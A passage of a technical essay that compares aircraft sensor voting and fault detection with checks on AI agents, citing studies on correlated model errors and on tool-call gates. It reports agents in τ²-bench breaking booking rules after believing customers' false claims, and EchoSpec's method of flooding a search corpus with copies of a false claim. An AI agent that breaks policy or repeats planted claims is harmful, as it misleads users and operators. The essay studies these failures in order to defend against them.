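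The argument is reasonable if the failures are independent and the limit works. It also shows why adding a second source and limiting authority are separate defences. The second vane lets the computer detect a disagreement, while the limits reduce the damage when there is nothing to compare or when both vanes are wrong in the same way.

### Limiting what an agent can change

An AI agent's closest equivalent to moving the stabiliser is calling a tool that changes something, such as a booking or an account. Many of these tools check only that the request is properly formed. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested whether ordinary code could block harmful changes.

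They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers. The agent has written rules on which bookings it may cancel or change, but the tools do not enforce all of them. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel a booking even if the airline's policy forbids it. The main agent was GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, which succeeded in 29.6% of 250 runs. In 78% of the failures, the database ended in a wrong state without any tool raising an error.

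In most of these cases, the agent broke a rule, sometimes because it believed a customer's false claim, and the tool carried out the request. Most did not involve a tool returning bad data, so the experiment provides good evidence about limiting authority but little about detecting faulty readings.

The researchers added four checks, which they call gates. Before each change, a gate looks at the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One gate enforces the cancellation rules and another forbids changes to the number of passengers. A third checks baggage changes, and the fourth requires the agent to read a record before changing it. The gates are fixed code and do not use a language model.

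With the gates, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost the same in a repeat with three times as many runs. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate had blocked something, which suggests that the gates caused the improvement.

Some gates were much more accurate than others. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, but 40 of those were changes the agent should have made. A gate that blocks correct actions stops a working system, just as a disagreement threshold does when it is too tight. Even a correct block doesn't ensure that the agent recovers. In one task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts.

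GPT-5.2, a stronger model, also tried to make forbidden changes. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, but the researchers ran this test only once, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points. In a set of retail tasks, where the tools already enforced most of the rules, gates did not help. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether more forceful instructions would have worked as well, and they evaluated the gates on the same tasks they had written them for.

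In one airline task, which is closer to the problem of a faulty sensor, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gate checked the database instead of using what the customer said. If the database had been wrong, the gate would have relied on the same false value as the agent.

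The limit on the MAX's total stabiliser movement doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on the stabiliser's position rather than the angle of attack. A harness could similarly keep its own record of how much money an agent has refunded and stop the agent at a fixed total. None of the four gates sets a cumulative limit. Without one, an agent that can refund at most $100 per call can still pay out $2,000 in 20 calls, much as the original MCAS, limited to 2.5 degrees per activation, could move the stabiliser much further by activating repeatedly.

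## Voting between redundant sensors, and shared causes that defeat it

The redesigned MCAS compares two vanes and switches itself off when their readings differ widely, because two readings alone don't show which vane is wrong. An aircraft's main flight controls can't simply switch off, so they usually have at least three sources for each important measurement and choose a value by voting. Voting works very well when a single sensor is faulty, but badly when one cause affects several sensors in the same way.

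### What each extra source adds

A third source lets a system outvote a faulty one and keep operating. The table shows what happens as sources fail one after another.

| Sources at the start | First fault | Second fault | Third fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Detects it | No protection | No protection |
| Three | Outvotes it | Detects it | No protection |
| Four | Outvotes it | Outvotes it | Detects it |

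The table assumes that the system removes each faulty source before the next one fails. If two of four sources fail at once and give the same wrong value, the vote is tied. To outvote *f* simultaneous faults that agree, a system needs 2*f* + 1 sources, so that the correct ones still form a majority. That means three sources for one fault and five for two.

### Mean, median and majority

Suppose three angle-of-attack vanes read 2.3, 2.5 and 50.6 degrees. The 2.3 and 50.6 come from the investigation of Qantas flight 72, and the 2.5 is invented.

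| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2.3 + 2.5 + 50.6) ÷ 3 | 18.5 |
| Median | The middle value | 2.5 |
| Majority, with a tolerance of 1 degree | 2.3 and 2.5 agree, so take their average | 2.4 |

The mean is the best of the three rules when all the sensors are healthy, because averaging reduces random noise. But it includes a third of each sensor's error, however absurd the reading.

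The median doesn't have this problem. If only one of three readings is wrong, the median is either a correct reading or a wrong one that lies between two correct ones, so its error is no larger than that of the worse healthy sensor. But the median always produces a number, even if all three readings are far apart, so designers usually combine it with a check for disagreement.

A majority rule can detect when no two readings agree. It needs a tolerance when it compares sensors, because two healthy vanes almost never give exactly the same angle. The rule is better suited to computers that perform the same calculation on the same data, since their outputs should be identical. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes voting among three such computers, called triple modular redundancy, as a way to deal with cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory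 or processor. If a particle hits one computer, the other two still give the same correct answer.

### The A330's airspeed rule

An Airbus A330 has three Pitot probes, tubes that face the oncoming air and measure its pressure. Each probe supplies a separate unit that calculates an airspeed. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' report on the loss of Air France flight 447, explains how the flight control computers combine the three speeds:

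1. They normally use the median.
2. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the remaining two.
3. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject both. The flight controls change to a mode called alternate 2 law, which no longer has the automatic protection against a high angle of attack.
4. If the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the controls also change to alternate 2 law, whether or not the three speeds agree.

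Suppose the three probes give speeds of 270, 272 and 274 knots. The computers use the median, 272. If ice blocks the third probe and its reading drops to 150, the median moves only to 270. The computers then reject the 150 and use 271, the average of the other two. If the second probe later ices up too and its reading drops to 190, the two remaining readings are 80 knots apart, and the computers reject both.

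Now suppose that the second and third probes ice up together and their readings drop to 160 and 150. The median of 270, 160 and 150 is 160, so the correct speed has become the outlier. The fourth rule can detect that the vote has gone wrong, without identifying the faulty probes, because the voted speed has fallen by 112 knots. A loss of even 30 knots in one second is a deceleration of about 1.6 g, far more than an airliner experiences in normal cruise. The rule would miss the fault if the two readings fell together more slowly.

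### The arithmetic of shared causes

The case for voting depends on faults being independent. Suppose each of three sensors has a probability *p* = 0.001 of being wrong during a flight. If their faults are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million. This is more than 300 times better than a single sensor.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's faults come from a cause that affects all three. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor, *β*. The probability of a shared fault is *βp*, or 0.0001, and each sensor also has a probability of 0.0009 of failing by itself. The probability that at least two are wrong is now roughly

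*βp* + 3[(1 − *β*)*p*]² ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0000024 ≈ 0.0001.

This is about 1 in 10,000, which is 34 times worse than with independent faults. Shared faults account for about 98% of it.

More sensors of the same kind would hardly help. With five sensors, three have to be wrong before the majority is wrong. If the faults were independent, this would make the system about 300 times safer than one with three sensors, but with a tenth of the faults shared, the improvement is only about 2%. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a twentieth would nearly halve the risk without adding any sensors. Making the sensors different from each other, or exposing them to different conditions, is therefore usually better than adding more copies. The same arithmetic applies to AI models that vote on an answer, if they tend to make the same mistakes.

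The model is crude because it counts any two wrong sensors as a lost vote. If one reads too high and the other too low, the correct reading is still the median. Independent faults sometimes cancel out this way. Shared causes are more dangerous because they often push sensors in the same direction.

### Two frozen vanes: Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao in the rain with 109 people on board. About eight minutes into the climb, at an outside temperature of −35°C, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes stopped moving, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigators. The flight recorder shows vane 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees and vane 2 at 4.6, while vane 3 kept working.

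The A321's flight control computers compare each vane's reading with the mean of all three and reject any vane whose reading differs from the mean by more than a threshold. As long as vanes 1 and 2 pass this test, the computers use only those two to control the aircraft. The third vane serves as a reference and a spare.

The comparison can flag the correct vane as faulty when the other two are stuck at nearly the same angle. If both frozen vanes read *a* and the correct one reads *c*, the mean is (2*a* + *c*)/3. The correct vane differs from the mean by two thirds of the gap between *a* and *c*, and each frozen vane differs by one third. As the gap grows, the correct vane therefore reaches the threshold first.

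The frozen readings of 4.5 degrees were harmless at first, because at low speed they were below the angle at which the computers start protecting the aircraft from a stall. That limit falls as the Mach number rises. By 08:03:52 the aircraft had reached Mach 0.675 and the limit had fallen to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection activated immediately and pushed the nose down.

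The co-pilot pulled the sidestick back as far as three quarters of its travel, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off after losing about 4,000 feet. The computers rejected the correct vane at 08:04:54, about a minute after the dive began, so the rejection didn't cause the dive. The computers were already using only the two frozen vanes, and the vote didn't make them stop.

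Using the median would have made little difference. Maintenance staff on the ground later suspected that the frozen vanes were reading too high. If so, the correct reading was below both, and the median would have been 4.2 degrees, exactly the limit at that moment. A slight increase in speed would still have triggered the protection.

The vote also made the fault harder for people to diagnose. The aircraft's fault system displayed a message about vane 3, so the maintenance staff suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, switching off the data unit connected to that vane. The crew tried this, but it didn't help. The staff then looked at the readings and realised that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off the second data unit, which left the computers with too few sources to keep the protection running. Nobody was hurt, but until then the captain had needed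 to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

The shared cause was probably ice, although the BFU examined the vanes and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain why they had stuck. The cause was clearer in the 2008 accident of an A320 near Perpignan. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water entered two of the vanes when workers rinsed the aircraft three days before the accident, then froze at about 32,000 feet.

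ATSB reports that Airbus had foreseen, for the A320 and again for the A330, that two similar wrong readings could outvote a correct one. For the A330, Airbus used failure analyses from the manufacturers of the data units to calculate a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. An analysis of those units might well miss water inside a vane, which is a separate part. Two cases on the A320 family within six years suggest that the real risk of a shared failure was higher than such an estimate would indicate.

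After the Lufthansa incident, Airbus warned that the protection could push the nose down even if the pilot pulled the stick all the way back. European regulators ordered airlines to adopt an emergency procedure in which pilots switch off two of the three data units. The procedure is meant to disable the protection, because pilots can't rely on the vote to identify the healthy vane.

### Two badly timed spikes: Qantas 72

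Only one of the three sources on Qantas 72 was faulty, so taking the median would have handled the fault. The A330 did this for most flight data, but it used a special rule for angle of attack because of an earlier problem with a shared cause.

The A330 has one vane on the left side of the fuselage and two close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the left one. In December 1991 this kind of error occurred on an A340 test flight, and the computers rejected a correct left vane. Airbus then redesigned the rule for both aircraft types. ATSB describes the new version:

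1. The computers normally use the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and limit how fast this average can change.
2. They compare all three vanes with the median 25 times a second. If a vane stays too far from the median for more than one second, they reject its data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. If vane 1 or 2 moves too far from the median, the computers immediately stop using the current readings and hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
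4. When the 1.2 seconds end, they take one new average of vanes 1 and 2. They do not compare this sample with the median or limit its rate of change. Normal operation then resumes.

The rule worked well against most faults. If a vane jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the computers would reject it after one second, before the 1.2-second hold ended. A single short spike would be over by the time they took the new sample. Airbus chose 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest the aircraft could safely use an old value while manoeuvring.

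On 7 October 2008, the faulty unit sent a spike that lasted less than a second, too short for the computers to reject the unit. A second spike was present exactly when the hold ended. The computers averaged its value of 50.6 degrees with the correct reading of 2.3 and got about 26 degrees, an angle at which the aircraft would stall. In response, one protective function moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 4 degrees in the nose-down direction, and another added 6 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

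The aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later, after a more complicated series of at least four spikes. By then a different flight control computer was controlling the elevators, because the first had detected an internal disagreement and given up control. The replacement used the same rule and received data from the same faulty unit, so the switch didn't prevent the second dive. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

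When Airbus assessed the rule in the early 1990s, it considered spikes and other failures of a single data unit and concluded that the rule could handle them all. The unit manufacturer's failure analysis did not include repeated spikes that the unit failed to flag. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but had only ever seen a few on any one flight. The gap was very hard to find by experience, since this was the only such accident in 28 million flight hours. Airbus could have found it more easily by asking what would happen if a wrong value arrived at the one moment when nothing checked it.

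Airbus later changed the rule, and ATSB (2011) reports that wrong data from any one of the three units can no longer affect it. The A320 family did not have this weakness because its rule had no hold period, but the Lufthansa flight showed that it was still vulnerable to two vanes freezing together.

### When a source sends different values to different receivers

A faulty sensor can also send different values to different computers. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals of the Byzantine army who have to agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A damaged wire can cause the same fault without any malice. If it carries a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, one computer may read it as 0 and another as 1.

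Suppose two healthy sensors read 2 and 6, and a faulty third sensor sends 2 to one computer and 6 to another. The first computer calculates median(2, 6, 2) = 2 and the second calculates median(2, 6, 6) = 6. Both results are within the range of the healthy sensors, but the computers disagree. If the aircraft compares its computers to find a faulty one, it may switch off a working computer.

Something similar contributed to the fault messages on Qantas 72. Each flight control computer has two channels that check each other's calculations, and the channels read the angle of attack at slightly different times. Because the spikes were so short, the channels briefly calculated with different values. This disagreement made the first computer give up control of the elevators.

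Computers can exchange the values they received to try to solve the problem, but three participants are not enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault. Suppose source A sends a value to computers B and C. B receives 1 from A, but C reports receiving 0. B would get these same messages whether A sent two different values or C reported the wrong one. If C is faulty, then A is working and B should use A's value of 1, so B has to use 1 whenever it receives these messages. By the same reasoning, C has to use 0 if it receives 0 from A and B reports 1. But if A is the faulty participant and sends 1 to B and 0 to C, then B uses 1 and C uses 0, so two working computers disagree.

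A fourth participant, D, solves this. B, C and D exchange the values they received from A. If A is faulty, all three still end up with the same set of values, so they can apply the same rule to it and get the same result. If C is faulty instead, B has A's value directly and the same value from D, and these two outvote C's report.

In general, tolerating *f* Byzantine faults takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants. With only 3*f*, one could divide them into three groups of *f*, any one of which might be entirely faulty. The three groups would be in the same position as A, B and C, and no rule could guarantee agreement.

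This limit applies only when messages are not authenticated. If A signs its messages in a way nobody can forge, C can't falsely report that A sent a 0, because it would need A's signature. If A did send both values, B and C can show each other the two signed messages and both conclude that A is faulty. Three participants are then enough to tolerate one fault. But signatures only prove where a value came from and that nobody changed it on the way, so a frozen vane's data unit could still sign the wrong angle.

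### The A320 recall of 2025

In late 2025, Airbus asked airlines to replace or modify flight control computers on a large part of the A320 fleet, about 6,000 aircraft according to Kammel and Philip (2025) in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*. Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Because the suspected fault was inside a computer, voting between sensors could not have prevented it, although voting between computers might have.

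The recall followed an incident on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records, says the aircraft lost about 100 feet and lists 22 minor injuries. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says the event lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer to another. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reproduces JetBlue's fault report, which identifies the second computer as the cause.

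The sun's role is doubtful. SIDC's *Single event upset*, from Belgium's solar research centre, notes that no solar proton storm was under way in late October, and that most specialists therefore consider a cosmic ray more likely. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European regulator's original emergency order, lists a malfunction of the computer as a possible contributing factor and doesn't mention radiation.

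A cosmic ray is close to the ideal fault for a voting system to handle, because one particle normally disturbs only one computer. Airliners should therefore tolerate such events easily, and Daniels suspects that they often do. He was surprised that the new software led to an incident so soon after its release. He guesses that it added a function that the other computer channels did not cross-check, and that it lacked enough protection of its own, such as triple copies of critical data. If he is right, the computers on the JetBlue flight never voted on the data that mattered. This is speculation, and the US investigation was continuing when he wrote in May 2026.

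Airlines fixed the problem by going back to the previous version of the software. Daniels describes a more direct defence from his work on the Airbus A380's landing gear. The software stored three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted, so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. The inverted copy also gives some protection against a shared cause. If a fault set all three copies to zero, the two ordinary copies would still agree, but the third would no longer be their inverse.

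## Whether an agent's second source is independent

Two sources that share a cause of error can agree on a wrong answer, and an agent's sources often share a database, a web page or training data. Voting still looks even more attractive for agents than for aircraft, because agents can usually get a second opinion easily. The table compares five second opinions that an agent could seek.

| Second opinion | Faults it can expose | Faults it shares with the first |
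|---|---|---|
| The same call repeated | Transient faults, such as a garbled response | Any lasting fault in the request, the tool or the data |
| Another tool over the same database | An ignored filter or a shortened list in the first tool | Wrong or missing records in the database |
| Another website | Mistakes that the first site made itself | Mistakes in whatever both sites copied |
| Another sample from the same model | Random slips in reasoning | False beliefs from training, and wrong values in the prompt |
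| A different model | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Misconceptions common to many models, and wrong values in the prompt |

### Repeating the call

An agent that repeats a call and gets the same value has ruled out only faults that vary from call to call. If the values differ, at least one is wrong, unless the data changed between the calls.

How much this helps depends on how many faults are transient. Suppose 10% of a tool's results are wrong, and a transient fault never produces the same wrong value twice. If four fifths of the faults are lasting, a matching second result lowers the chance of an error from 10% to only about 8%. If one fifth are lasting, the chance falls to about 2%. Real tools probably fall between Zhang and colleagues' fault, which never recurred, and Dip and colleagues' faults, which always did.

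Repeating a call can also do harm if the tool changes something. For example, a second payment request might pay the customer twice.

### Another tool over the same database

An agent might look up a customer through a company's API and then query the database directly. If the API ignored a filter, the two results will probably differ. But if someone mistyped the customer's address, both will contain the error. The 737 MAX had a similar weakness, since a miscalibrated vane could make both of the electrical pickups inside it give wrong readings.

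Two tools can also contain the same programming mistake, even if different people wrote them. Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of whether such programs fail independently appeared in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those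 of a heavily tested reference program.

If program *i* fails on a fraction *p*ᵢ of inputs and the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇).

If *P*₁ is the probability that exactly one program fails, the probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. At the measured failure rates, the expected number of such inputs in the million is about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

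Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct outputs on 99% of inputs. But about half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible cases. Shared teaching can't fully explain this, because every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

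### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had not tested the method properly. They objected that the programming was casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, with a six-page specification. They also said the experimenters had not documented how they kept the programmers apart. In their own study at UCLA, Avizienis and his colleagues found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance testing.

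Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Their programmers were told not to discuss the work, and some were 3,000 miles apart. They also pointed out that the UCLA study counted identical faults, not simultaneous failures. Two programs can contain different faults and still fail on the same input, so the UCLA count doesn't show that failures were independent.

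The reply is convincing on these points, and a NASA-led group that included one of the critics reached the same conclusion in a replication with 20 programs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the group's report, explains that the success of redundant hardware may not carry over to software, because design faults may not be independent in the way that failures from wear tend to be.

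The objection about size is stronger. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, and they acknowledged that their result might not extend to other programs. They did not conclude that voting was useless. A single program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while a majority of three failed on about 0.004%. If the failures had been independent, the majority would have failed on only about 0.0001%.

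In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They tested 48 programs, written in three languages with models from several companies. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle.

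Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times. Of the groups that failed, nearly all did so about 419 times, which suggests that voting removed the unusual mistakes and left the common one.

Testing can reveal dependence, but it can't prove independence to the standard that aircraft require. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable.

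### Three websites with one origin

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models notice when web pages repeat a single weak source. In one invented case, every page gives 1204 as the year Veramoor was founded, but the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini answered that the date was "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to the guess.

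Suppose an agent is looking for a year that must be either 1204 or 1240, and three search results give 1204. Both years are equally likely at first, and a page of this kind normally gives the right year 80% of the time. One page giving 1204 makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of that year. If the three pages were independent, together they would make the odds 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

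But suppose the agent opens the pages and finds that an encyclopedia cites a travel guide, which cites a local history blog, which cites the forum post. The encyclopedia and the guide would have repeated whatever year the blog gave, so their agreement adds no evidence. If the blog's author had researched the date, the odds would be 4 to 1. Because the blog copied a guess, the odds are still 1 to 1, as they were before the agent searched.

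Checking one step back isn't always enough, because two chains of pages that look separate can lead back to the same origin, as they do in some of Jiao and colleagues' cases. Across 100 cases with a weak origin, seven of the 12 models presented the claim as established in 29–96% of their answers. The other five did so in 0–5%. These five still accepted 79–100% of claims that had independent primary sources, so they weren't just cautious about everything.

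Some of the good results depended on the wording of the original page. When all the pages used the same neutral style and only the citations differed, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet accepted most of the claims with a single origin. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus clearly distinguished claims with one origin from claims with two.

Copies can also stop an agent from finding better evidence. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages that still contained the correct one. Search agents built on fairly small models then gave the false answer to 58–73% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

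Among three of the agents examined more closely, the share of runs that found the correct passage fell from 53–72% with one copy of the false claim to 20–31% with eight. When these agents did find the correct passage, they followed the false claim no more often with eight copies than with one. The copies therefore did harm mainly by filling the top search results and leading the agents to stop searching early.

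*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 models, which generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference.

### Another sample from the same model

A model's answers vary because it chooses its words partly at random. Asking it the same question again can reveal a mistake it makes only some of the time, but not one it makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a model's wrong default answer a self-consistent error when 15 random samples all share its meaning.

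Such errors can be common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For a smaller model that reasoned step by step, the figure was 28%. Agreement predicted correctness in every condition, but only weakly. These models are old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

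Sampling the model again helps even less when a tool is faulty, because each sample normally starts from the same prompt, including the tool's output. If the tool returned only half the rows, every sample will add up the same half.

### A different model

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set and 42% in the other. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

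Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Part of the overlap probably comes from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But a vote among models won't correct an error they share, whether it comes from the models or from the question.

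A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, a majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If *k* models have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, the estimate is

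*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when judging how two sentences were related, so together they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent. The test treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with that majority.

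The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2%. A calculation based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, but voting among the models could not have produced a correct answer to any of them.

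Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With these correlations, the formula gives a 9.8% chance that both models accept a false claim if they are from the same family, and 8.2% if they are not. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but one model accepts only 10% of false claims, the chance is 6.3%. In this example, choosing a more accurate second model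 therefore helps more than choosing one from a different family.

More capable models don't always fail more alike. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that the failures of stronger models' programs overlapped less with those of other models' programs. Voting among programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would give, compared with less than 30% for programs from one model. They measured whether programs failed the same tests, while Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, so both results may be right.

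These studies measured the models' own mistakes, not their responses to a faulty tool. A second model that reads the same wrong tool result may not help, even if its beliefs are completely different from the first model's. Similarly, switching flight control computers on Qantas 72 didn't help, because both computers used data from the same faulty unit. A second model is much more useful if it can gather its own evidence.

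### Counting origins instead of answers

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) traces each web source back to its "evidence root", such as the interview, experiment or dataset that produced the claim. It counts sources with the same root as one, and requires at least two different roots before it treats a claim as independently supported. Two newspapers that reprint the same press release would count as one source.

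For tools, the designer also needs to know what happened to a value after it was recorded. Two services might read different databases that both import the same file every night. Two others might start from separate measurements but convert the units with the same faulty software. Separate measurements can also share a cause of error, as the frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829 did. A success marker such as isError doesn't include any of this information, so the tool or the harness has to supply it. If a result's origin is unknown, it is safest not to count it as independent confirmation.

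Access to citations may not stop a model from overstating weakly sourced claims. When Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the full map of citations, it presented 22 of 30 weakly sourced claims as established. When they told it outright that the sources were weak, it presented none of the claims as established.

That conclusion also has to reach the model that writes the answer. GPT-4o correctly identified 97 of 100 weak origins when asked directly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's label to the summary reduced that number to three. A harness could do the same by storing the number of distinct origins in a separate field and passing it along with the answer.

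## Checking a sensor against a calculated value

Two frozen vanes can outvote a correct one, and extra vanes of the same kind might freeze as well. Another way to check a reading is to calculate what it should be from different kinds of measurement. Engineers call this analytical redundancy. The calculation needs a model, a set of equations that relate the measurements to each other. The system then subtracts the prediction from the reading:

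*r* = *y* − *ŷ*

Here *y* is the reading, *ŷ* is the value the model predicts, and *r* is the residual. When the sensor works and the model is accurate, the residual stays near zero, apart from noise. The system must then test whether the residual is too large to be noise.

These ideas are about 50 years old. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), by Alan Willsky of MIT, already compared several families of methods. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky treat calculating the residual and making the decision as separate stages. They argue that a system can tolerate errors in its model if its designers choose the residuals well.

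### Using the wind to find a blocked airspeed probe

In an example from the BEA's report on Air France 447, an A330 is cruising at 35,000 feet into a 30-knot headwind when ice blocks an airspeed probe. The ice lowers the pressure the probe measures, and the indicated Mach number falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

| Quantity | True value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
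| Outside air temperature | −54°C | −31°C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The aircraft's inertial unit works out the ground speed from measured accelerations, so ice in the probe doesn't affect it. The unit subtracts the true airspeed from the ground speed to get the wind. With an airspeed of 461 knots and a 30-knot headwind, the ground speed is 431 knots. When the indicated airspeed falls to 182 knots, the calculated wind becomes a tailwind of 431 − 182 = 249 knots.

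BEA uses the example to show how icing corrupts other flight data, but the same numbers can also test the airspeed. If a tailwind counts as positive, the wind before the icing was −30 knots. Assuming that it hasn't changed, the airspeed should be

*ŷ* = 431 − (−30) = 461 knots,

and the residual is 182 − 461 = −279 knots. Either the wind has changed by 279 knots or a measurement is wrong. The forecast for Air France 447's route showed a jet stream of only 85 knots nearby, so a faulty measurement is far more likely. This test works even if all three probes ice up together and their airspeeds agree.

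An error in the ground speed could produce the same impossible wind. The outside air temperature helps tell the two faults apart, because the aircraft uses the Mach number to calculate it. A blocked probe therefore makes the air seem 23 degrees warmer, while a wrong ground speed would leave the calculated temperature at −54°C.

Comparing the airspeed with the Mach number and temperature would not reveal the fault, because all three depend on the same bad pressure measurement. Mach 0.3 at −31°C is 182 knots, so the three wrong values are consistent.

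### Parity equations and observers

The wind test assumes that the wind changes slowly, which is usually but not always true. *Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980) recommends building residuals mainly on relations that engineers know accurately. For example, acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, for every aircraft in all weather. An aircraft's speed also affects its acceleration through aerodynamic forces, but engineers know those forces only roughly.

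Suppose a computer reads the speed *v* and the acceleration *a* every *T* seconds, and *k* is the number of the reading. Over a short step,

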